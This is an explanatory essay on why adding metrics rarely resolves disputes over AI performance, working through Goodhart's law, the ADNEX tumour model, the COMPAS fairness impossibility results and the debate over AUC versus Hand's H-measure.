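# Why Multiple Metrics Do Not Settle Disputes About AI Performance

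## What a metric is for, and why people propose using several

In AI evaluation, a metric is a number that people compute from a system's behaviour and use to judge the system or choose between systems. Examples include accuracy on a set of exam questions, the share of tumours that a diagnostic model detects, and the time a programmer saves by working with an AI assistant. People often disagree about such numbers. A language model may lead on one test and trail on another, and a court's risk score may look fair by one calculation and biased by another. A common response is to ask for more metrics, either reported side by side or combined into a single score. This often helps, but many disputes have continued anyway, for different reasons.

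A metric is meant to track a goal, which is what the people using it want from the system. They usually can't measure the goal directly, so they measure a proxy, something that tends to go along with it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) uses the example of height as a proxy for basketball skill. Taller people tend to play better, so a coach who can measure only height should prefer a tall stranger to a short one. But among the very tallest people, the best few players are probably not the tallest few, so a coach who picks the whole team by height will probably miss some of the best players.

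*EngThrive* (2026), which describes a scheme for measuring software developers' work, distinguishes measures from metrics. A measure is a fact about the world, such as the players' heights listed in a match programme. It becomes a metric when an organisation selects it and gives it a target, and that step is "a statement of values".

AI systems often depend on proxies that are easy to overlook. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a finding by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records showed a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received the billing code for one, so the model had largely learned to pick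 out people who use a lot of health care.

### Four counts

Many AI systems sort cases into two groups, and arguments about them tend to come down to four counts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real example. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can decide between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data cover 894 women. If doctors treat every woman with an estimated probability of 10% or more as high risk, the counts are these:

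| | Low risk | High risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tumour | 296 true negatives | 164 false positives | 460 |
| Malignant tumour | 20 false negatives | 414 true positives | 434 |
| Total | 316 | 578 | 894 |

A positive is a case the system flags, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the system was right. A false positive here is a woman with a benign tumour who would go to advanced surgery based on the model's estimate. A false negative is a woman with a malignant tumour who would not.

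Dividing these counts in different ways gives different metrics. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of malignant tumours that the model flagged (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of benign tumours that it did not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). The false negative rate is the share of malignant tumours that it missed (5%), and the false positive rate is the share of benign tumours that it flagged (36%). Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of women flagged as high risk who had a malignant tumour (414 of 578, or 72%). Accuracy is the share of all classifications that were correct (79%).

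All of these figures are correct, and they describe the same model on the same set of patients. A supporter of ADNEX can cite the 95%, and a critic can cite the 64%. The hospital can't settle the disagreement by changing the threshold, because a higher one spares some women an unnecessary operation but misses more malignant tumours.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy that works well tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The best-known version is the one Marilyn Strathern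 published in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Machine learning is unusually exposed to this problem, because training a model means adjusting it until some number improves. The optimisation pressure on a metric is how hard people select or train a system to score well on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a metric and the goal it stands for can fail under such pressure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), gives a basketball example of each.

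Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect metric is the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scorers selects for both skill and luck. In MIRI's example, height is the metric for basketball ability, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. If skill and noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, someone who scores 3 units above average is, on average, only 1.5 units above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can escape this effect. It is fairly mild, since high scorers are still better than the rest, though by less than the difference in their scores.

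Extremal Goodhart concerns values far outside the range in which anyone checked the metric. Height may help ordinary basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

In causal Goodhart, people raise the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. MIRI gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. Manheim (2018) gives a more realistic example in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Students at the front of a class tend to get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest students there, the correlation probably disappears.

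Adversarial Goodhart requires other people who have their own goals, learn what the metric is and respond to it. Aspiring professionals, for example, lie about their height. Thomas and Uminsky give a more serious example from England, where hospitals in the 2000s faced targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but when patients were surveyed, only 69% said they had been.

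*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that optimising a proxy does not always turn harmful, but that a positive correlation between proxy and goal does not establish that the best policy by the proxy is the best by the goal, so designers need to test a proxy under the pressure they will actually apply. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the result of very strong pressure depends on how common extreme values are in the error, which is the gap between proxy and goal, compared with the goal itself. If extreme values are more common in the goal, extreme scores mostly reflect real quality and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, top scores come increasingly from error, and further optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful.

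Manheim and Garrabrant analyse the case of a single metric and remark in a footnote that using multiple metrics "follows similar dynamics". They do not argue for this, but it should hold because an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several metrics into one score or ranking, creates a new metric that can fail in the same four ways.

### The case for using several anyway

Similar dynamics can still be much gentler, and the argument for several metrics is a strong one.

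A single metric can miss a serious fault. ADNEX does very well on a metric called AUROC, which means that, given a random woman with a malignant tumour and another with a benign one, it usually assigns the higher probability of malignancy to the first. It does so 91% of the time. But AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration, a second kind of metric, compares the estimates with what actually happened, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX's probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the estimated probabilities, but they warn against 15 of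 the 32 metrics they examine.

Combining several metrics can also reduce noise. Replacing the single metric in the bell-curve example with the average of four, each with independent noise of the same size, cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. Someone who scores 3 units above average is then, on average, 2.4 units above average in skill, up from 1.5. Manheim similarly suggests that the coach use a weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of basketball skills and experience. The benefit is smaller when the metrics' errors are positively correlated. If any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four metrics raises the figure only to about 1.8, and however many such metrics the coach adds, the variance of the noise never falls below half its original value.

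Leaving something out of a metric is also a decision. Manheim observes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, the school has a reason to neglect science, art and physical education. Theorists have since turned this worry into a theorem about AI systems. Adding even a crude metric, such as hours spent in arts classes, weakens that incentive somewhat. *EngThrive* describes a software intervention that looked harmful on metrics of speed but turned out to do no harm, and was enormously valuable on metrics of how well the developers were thriving. With the speed metrics alone, managers would have judged it a failure or never tried it.

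People also propose using several metrics to reduce gaming. Manheim expects a trick that works on one metric to do less for the whole set, because different metrics usually call for different behaviour and some conflict. Thomas and Uminsky borrow an example from Andrew Likierman, writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, in which the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity, and respect and mentoring. This is a plausible remedy, but the example doesn't show whether the firm's lawyers gamed the system any less. Gaming is also not always bad. *EngThrive* describes an organisation that deliberately gamed the time new hires took to submit their first code change, by giving them trivial changes on day one, and got lasting benefits from it.

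Thomas and Uminsky make the most complete proposal. They want evaluators to report a slate of several metrics side by side rather than combine them into one score. To judge diversity at a technology company, for instance, they would look beyond hiring rates to promotion, retention and share ownership. They also want evaluators to combine the numbers with qualitative accounts, because nobody can foresee every problem users will have or know in advance which numbers to collect. And they want the people most affected by a system to help design the metrics. Much of the proposal's value comes from these last two requirements. In the English hospitals, for example, the gap between 90% and 69% came to light because somebody asked the patients.

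Public bodies have also moved towards using several measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reported on a pilot evaluation called ARIA, which combined laboratory tests of models, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field trials. It drew on both expert judgements and the testers' own impressions. NIST has since drafted a method for organisations to assemble their own series of test events instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

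Manheim favours diversification but acknowledges its limits. Testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on every test, and evaluators must check each new metric for loopholes. A system can also score well on every metric and still fail to achieve the goal. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that medical models with good discrimination (which AUROC measures) and good calibration after deployment can still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do badly because they were not treated, and the prediction will look accurate.

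### What a dispute may turn on

More metrics will settle a dispute if the two sides disagree only because they lack information. Four other questions can keep them disagreeing, and people arguing about "performance" seldom say which one they mean. In each of the following cases, the dispute depends on at least one of these questions.

It is sometimes mathematically impossible for a system to satisfy all the metrics at once. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved this for two fairness criteria in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Both criteria use the same four counts as the table above. Forecasters face a related problem when no single forecast is best on every measure of error.

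People can also disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. The 10% threshold for ADNEX implies that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds between 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, and 40%, which means accepting 1.5. Two surgeons could therefore agree on every count in the table and still disagree about whom to operate on. The same issue comes up when comparing classifiers, and when deciding whether a language model should lose more marks for a wrong answer than for "I don't know".

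Metrics may become less reliable when people train a system to score well on them. Several metrics may agree because they are right or because they share the same mistake, and training against them will tend to produce a system that exploits any shared mistake. Evidence on this comes from machine translation and from training language models on lists of criteria.

The parties to a dispute may not share a goal. Two people who rank language models differently may want different things from a model, and people can use the phrase "how much AI speeds up research" to mean different things without realizing it. Manheim gives the example of a committee whose members have incompatible aims, where there may be no metric that even correlates positively with what each member wants.

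## Two correct measures of fairness in the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. American judges can consider the score when deciding on bail or, in some states, a sentence. The tool does not use race as an input. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that it was biased against black defendants. Its maker Northpointe, now called Equivant, analysed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge.

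ProPublica had used a public records request to get the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and had matched them to later arrests. It counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score from 5 to 10 as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
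| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended and compared COMPAS's error rates by race. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

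Northpointe compared defendants who had received the same rating. Of the 2,174 black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 1,369 reoffended, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 63%. Of the 854 white defendants rated as higher risk, 505 reoffended, a PPV of 59%. The rating therefore indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, and Northpointe dismissed ProPublica's error rates as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

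In its reply that July, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. This seems right, because a judge who knows the score wants to know whether the person will reoffend, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants to know how likely the tool was to rate them high-risk.

Both sides' main figures are correct but easy to mix up. ProPublica's reply at one point gives 45% and 23% as the shares of *higher-risk* black and white defendants whom the tool misclassified. Those shares were 37% and 41%, so the higher share was for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar mistake with the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a rating should raise the odds of reoffending. It infers from this ratio, which was larger for white defendants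 (2.23 against 1.61), that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black one. By its own counts, the figures were 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants, because white defendants' odds were lower to begin with.

Further metrics ruled out some explanations for the disparity, but they did not show that Northpointe's figures were wrong. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had set the cutoff too low by grouping medium scores with high ones. The disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, with black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to receive one. Chouldechova checked whether criminal history explained the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after adjusting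 for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, so these factors accounted for only part of the gap.

### Why the two measures conflict

The conflict comes from the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Call the base rate p. If the false negative rate is FNR, the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, so true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. The PPV then determines how many false positives come with them. If 60% of flags are right, every three true positives come with two false ones, and in general each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

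FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group, half reoffend. The tool flags 390 of those 600 people and 260 of the 600 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 43%. In the second group, 40% reoffend. The tool flags 312 of those 480 people and 208 of the 720 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 29%. The false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the PPV and false negative rate are the same in both groups.

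The Broward County figures necessarily fit the formula. It gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants.

Chouldechova used this identity to prove that if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exception is when the tool produces no false positives, because the PPV is then 100% and the base rate drops out of the identity. The result holds regardless of how the tool was built or what data was used.

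*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, rather than for yes-or-no ratings based on them. It considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend; the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups; and the average score for people who do not reoffend is also the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

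A short calculation shows why. The average of a calibrated score over a whole group equals the group's base rate, p. If reoffenders have an average score of x and everyone else has an average of y, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS was far from perfect, ranking the risk of any two defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

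The base rates are themselves uncertain, because a new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the data may record many reoffenders as people who did not reoffend. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) add in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group after a crime, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is. If the true rates of offending were equal, the theorems would not rule out a tool that was fair by all of these measures. But nobody has a record of those rates, and collecting more arrest data would reproduce the same distortion. The distortion would also make both sides' figures suspect, including ProPublica's false positive rates, which count anyone who was not rearrested as someone who did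 not reoffend.

### What it costs to equalise error rates

The gap in false positive rates can have serious consequences. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule under which everyone with a high-risk rating gets the longer of two sentences. If the sentences differed by a year, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants.

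Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while keeping the PPV equal, would make COMPAS miss about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. Equalising the false negative rates instead would leave the false positive rates unequal. If black defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate as white defendants, the identity implies that their false positive rate would be 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants.

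The remaining possibility is to equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best choice in some cases. Suppose both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for all defendants together, 32% false positives and 37% false negatives. Then 67% of the black defendants whom the tool flagged would reoffend, but only 56% of the white ones. White defendants could then complain that, by Northpointe's measure, the tool flagged them too readily.

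*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. It would then jail some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same estimated risk. The paper also proves that a single threshold does best at preventing violent crime once the costs of detention are subtracted, and finds that the trade-off between this goal and equal false positive rates can be large in Broward County. The calculation leaves out long-term effects and depends on how one weighs detention against crime.

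Equal false positive rates are also a poor target, because a change that helps nobody can equalize them. The rate's denominator is everyone in the data who did not reoffend. Suppose the police had arrested about 1,640 more black people who posed little risk, and COMPAS had correctly rated all of them as low risk. The false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, exactly the white level. The same 805 people would still have been wrongly rated higher risk, and 1,640 more would have been arrested. Sharad Goel, a co-author of Corbett-Davies, warns more generally in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can hurt the groups it is meant to protect.

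### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

A more radical response is to deny that one of the two metrics measures fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are an "incoherent standard" and that nobody should want them for their own sake.

Long's main example is a teacher marking papers from two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, one in five of the Bs the teacher gives is a mistake (2 of 10 in Section 1 and 4 of 20 in Section 2). So among the papers that deserve an A, 2 of 20 get a B in Section 1 (10%), compared with 4 of 10 in Section 2 (40%).

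One of those four, whom Long calls Filbert, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way, and a B would have had the same one-in-five chance of being wrong. If he has no reason to prefer Section 1, he can complain that his own grade is wrong, but not that the grading was unfair to Section 2.

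Long also imagines a government using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of arrest instead of jailing them. Equalising false positive rates would then mean setting a higher risk threshold for black defendants, so some white people would get money while black people at the same risk were refused it. This is a strong objection, since people who favour equal false positive rates in the bail case probably do so because they help a disadvantaged group there, and the metric does not guarantee that.

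The grading example is less convincing as a model of COMPAS. Filbert's paper would have been the same in either section, but a defendant's criminal record might have been different if he had belonged to another race. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same behaviour, a black defendant with several prior arrests might have had fewer arrests and a lower score if he had been white, so he, unlike Filbert, has a reason to prefer the other group. Long accepts that such policing probably makes COMPAS a miscalibrated measure of actual crime, and would correct for that directly. On this view, the fault would lie in the data, and equalising false positive rates would correct it only by luck.

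Without equal false positive rates, fairness depends heavily on calibration, which is a weak safeguard on its own. A tool that gave every black defendant in Broward County a score of 51% and every white defendant 39% would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but a judge who used it to detain everyone above 50% would jail all of the black defendants and none of the white ones. Long agrees that calibration is not sufficient, and that courts also need accurate predictions and a justified threshold. Long also allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further mistake may do more damage to that community, which could justify a higher threshold for that group.

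Other philosophers are divided. Brian Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin, and an algorithm that predicts from the coin's known bias whether it will land heads. The algorithm seems perfectly fair, yet it can violate most of the proposed criteria when groups hold different mixes of coins. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply is that the example does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them. Some philosophers defend a version of equal error rates as a requirement of fair procedure, and others question whether calibration deserves its special status. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. By the theorem, however, a score that satisfied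 both conditions when base rates differed would have to give up full calibration.

These arguments may well persuade someone to drop a metric, but they are moral arguments, and ProPublica's and Northpointe's tables can't settle them. Mitchell and colleagues write that genuinely conflicting goals "are not resolved by more data".

### Calibrating the score and equalising the decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a technical way to get more of both calibration and equal error rates. They require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no rating to have equal error rates, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues put all their conditions on the score and Chouldechova put all of hers on the rating.

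Their method starts with the most accurate score available and then blurs it. For example, it could take equal numbers of people with scores of 40% and 60% and give all of them 50%. The new score is still calibrated, because half of these people will reoffend. But with a cutoff of 54%, those who had 60% no longer count as high risk. Choosing whose scores to blur separately for each group makes it possible to equalise the error rates. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS with that cutoff, it eliminated the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

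This is an advance, since many people had taken the theorems to mean that it was impossible. But it doesn't satisfy the measure Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS, equal predictive values. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values must still differ between the groups, so a high-risk rating would be stronger evidence about one group than about the other, even though each individual score was calibrated.

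There are other costs:

- The blurring is partly random, so two defendants with identical records can get different scores.
- The method needs to know each person's race.
- It works for a cutoff fixed in advance. A judge who prefers another one may bring the disparities back. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend the guarantee to a range of cutoffs, but the scores become less accurate and the method works in fewer cases.
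- The decisions get worse by the decision-maker's own standard.

They measured the last of these in a simulation of lending that equalised only the share of creditworthy applicants who got a loan. That share fell from 79.5% to 72.7% for more educated applicants and rose from 66.1% to 72.7% for less educated applicants. The lender's loss rose about 3%, from 0.517 to 0.532, and also requiring calibration did not increase it further. The common practice of leaving out sensitive information did worse, with a loss of 0.591 and fewer loans for creditworthy applicants in both groups. Whether a 3% increase in loss is acceptable depends on how much one values equal access and on who bears it.

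### An index of disagreement

When fairness metrics conflict, it may help to measure by how much. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to do this. For each metric, the index rescales the results so that the group with the lowest value gets 0 and the group with the highest gets 1, and it also ranks the groups. It then compares every pair of metrics and averages the differences in rescaled values and in ranks. Zero means perfect agreement, and Alsayed treats anything above 1 as substantial disagreement.

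Alsayed tested the index on face recognition, using a public set of photographs called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The data have no demographic labels, so Alsayed divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names: A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for the FaceNet model, depending on the threshold for declaring a match, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for the ArcFace model. Alsayed concludes that disagreement is a fundamental property of evaluating fairness with several metrics.

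Alsayed's illustrative results for the four groups do not support this very well. Accuracy falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.83 while false positive and false negative rates both rise, so all three metrics rank the groups in the same order from best to worst. Yet the formula gives an index of about 0.91, because it treats the difference in direction between accuracy, where higher is better, and error rates, where lower is better, as disagreement. Reversing accuracy so that high means bad for every metric lowers the index to about 0.02. This difference in direction could therefore account for much of the disagreement that Alsayed reports. The illustrative figures are also inconsistent with each other. The first group has a 5% false positive rate and a 3% false negative rate, so its accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, but Alsayed gives it as 90%.

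A corrected index would still work poorly in a case like COMPAS. With only two groups, the rescaling always gives one of them 0 and the other 1, so the 4-point gap in predictive value would count as much as the 21-point gap in false positive rates. Alsayed acknowledges that the index does not account for how important each metric is, which is what ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about.

A corrected index might have a more modest use as a screening tool. If it were close to zero, an auditor would know that the choice of metric made little difference to which group fared worst, and could move on. If it were high, the auditor would learn only that someone has to choose a metric, which was already clear in Broward County by the summer of 2016.

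## Comparing classifiers when the costs of errors are unstated

Deciding which of two classifiers is better can be difficult even when nobody is arguing about fairness. Suppose a clinic has to choose between two screening tests, A and B. It tries both on the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, with these results:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 60 | 95 |
| Cases missed | 40 | 5 |
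| False alarms | 90 | 360 |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 40% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 63.5% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.750 | 0.775 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

B finds 35 more cases than A and raises 270 more false alarms, or about 7.7 for each extra case. The clinic should choose B if missing a case does more harm than 7.7 false alarms, and A otherwise. The clinic can't work out the harm of a missed case from the table, because that harm depends on the disease, the treatment and what patients care about.

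Anyone who picks a test by one of these metrics still assumes something about that harm. Accuracy, for example, counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. By that standard, the clinic should use neither test, since declaring everyone healthy would be 90% accurate.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the performance of a score-producing classifier at every threshold, with recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. If the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nobody, both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold moves the classifier's point on the curve up and to the right, until it flags everyone. A perfect classifier's curve runs up the left side and along the top, while the curve of a classifier that does no better than chance follows the diagonal.

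AUC, also called AUROC, is the area under this curve, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for a useless one. It is the ranking metric on which ADNEX scored 0.91. Users don't have to specify a threshold or any costs to calculate it, and two researchers with the same data will get the same figure.

If one classifier's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, that classifier is better whatever the errors cost, and AUC ranks it first. If the curves cross, each classifier is better for some costs. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) expects curves to cross often, because people usually compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best throughout.

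The curves for A and B also cross. Each test gives only a yes or no result, so its curve has a single point between the two corners. When straight lines join that point to the corners, the area under the curve is the average of recall and specificity, a formula listed in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025). The area is (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 for A and (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775 for B.

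In this average, each sick person makes up 1/100 of recall and each healthy person 1/900 of specificity, so one miss lowers AUC by as much as nine false alarms. B scores higher because nine is more than 7.7. But the nine depends only on how many sick and healthy people were in the trial, not on how bad a miss is.

Lombardo and colleagues propose a weighted accuracy that explicitly weights sick people by the harm of a miss and healthy people by the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, A gets 75% and B gets 77.5%, the same as their AUCs. If it is five times as harmful, A gets 79% and B gets 72.5%.

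### Hand's charge of incoherence

When classifiers produce a range of scores, it is harder to see what AUC implies about costs. Hand worked this out and concluded that AUC is "fundamentally incoherent". The argument has five steps:

1. Let c be the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. If a miss is nine times as bad, c is 10%. The loss is then c times the share of people who are false alarms, plus (1 − c) times the share who are misses.
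2. For any c, some threshold gives the smallest loss. It is the score at which a person's probability of being positive equals c.
3. Users seldom know c exactly, but they may have a rough idea of it. They can express this as a probability distribution over c and average the smallest loss over that distribution.
4. Each value of c has its own best threshold, so a distribution over costs is also a distribution over thresholds. Suppose the thresholds have the same distribution as the scores the classifier gives to the whole population. If p is the share of positives, the average loss then works out as 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC), so ranking classifiers by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average loss.
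5. Different classifiers give different scores. The distribution over costs therefore changes from one classifier to the next.

We can do the same calculation manually for the two tests. Of the 150 people A flags, 40% have the disease, and of the other 850, 4.7% do. Hand's average for A therefore puts 15% of the weight on the case where a miss is as bad as 1.5 false alarms, and 85% on the case where it is as bad as about 20. For B, it puts 45.5% of the weight on a miss being as bad as 3.8 false alarms and 54.5% on it being as bad as 108. The average losses are 0.045 for A and 0.0405 for B, which match the formula.

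On this reading, AUC mainly reflects how A would perform if a miss were as bad as 20 false alarms, and how B would perform if a miss were as bad as 108. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. How bad it is to miss a case depends on the disease, so it must be the same whichever test missed it.

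### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, is also based on an average of the smallest loss, but it uses the same distribution over c for every classifier. The formula is H = 1 − L/Lmax, where L is the classifier's average loss and Lmax is the average loss of a classifier that can't tell the two groups apart. H is therefore 0 for such a classifier and 1 for a perfect one.

Hand wants users to choose a cost distribution that fits their problem, and also to report H with a standard distribution so that others can compare results. He proposed Beta(2,2) as the standard because a uniform distribution would give extreme costs as much weight as moderate ones. The Beta(2,2) density is 6c(1 − c), which peaks where the two errors cost the same and falls to zero at both extremes.

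This default is awkward for rare conditions. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) mention researchers whose positive cases made up 2.4% and 0.032% of their data. If both errors are equally bad, someone with such data loses very little by flagging nobody. But people usually consider it worse to misclassify the rarer class. In credit card fraud, for example, a false alarm may require a phone call from the bank, while a miss can cost thousands of dollars.

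The revised default is Beta(1 + p, 2 − p), which peaks at c = p. If there are 1,000 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one, it peaks where missing a fraud costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos write that the default reduces to Beta(2,2) when the classes are the same size, but their formula gives the slightly flatter Beta(1.5,1.5).

Both versions of H reverse the AUC ranking of the two tests. The original default gives A 0.14 and B 0.06, and the revised default gives A 0.22 and B 0.14. B is still the better test when a miss is more than 7.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but the original default puts only about 4% of its weight on that range, and the revised default about 17%. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic would choose the wrong test by following either version.

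Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledge an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in the choice of distribution. Using the share of positives as a guide to costs is also questionable. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the rarity of a disease, which depends on the population, need not be proportional to the severity of the errors, which depends on the decision.

### Whether AUC has a coherent reading

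Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but not the assumption that users always choose the best threshold. Some users don't know about ROC curves, and the threshold that works best on test data may not work best for later patients.

If a user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and every value of the cost parameter c is equally likely, the user's expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises. The distribution of costs is the same for every classifier, so AUC is a coherent measure under this interpretation.

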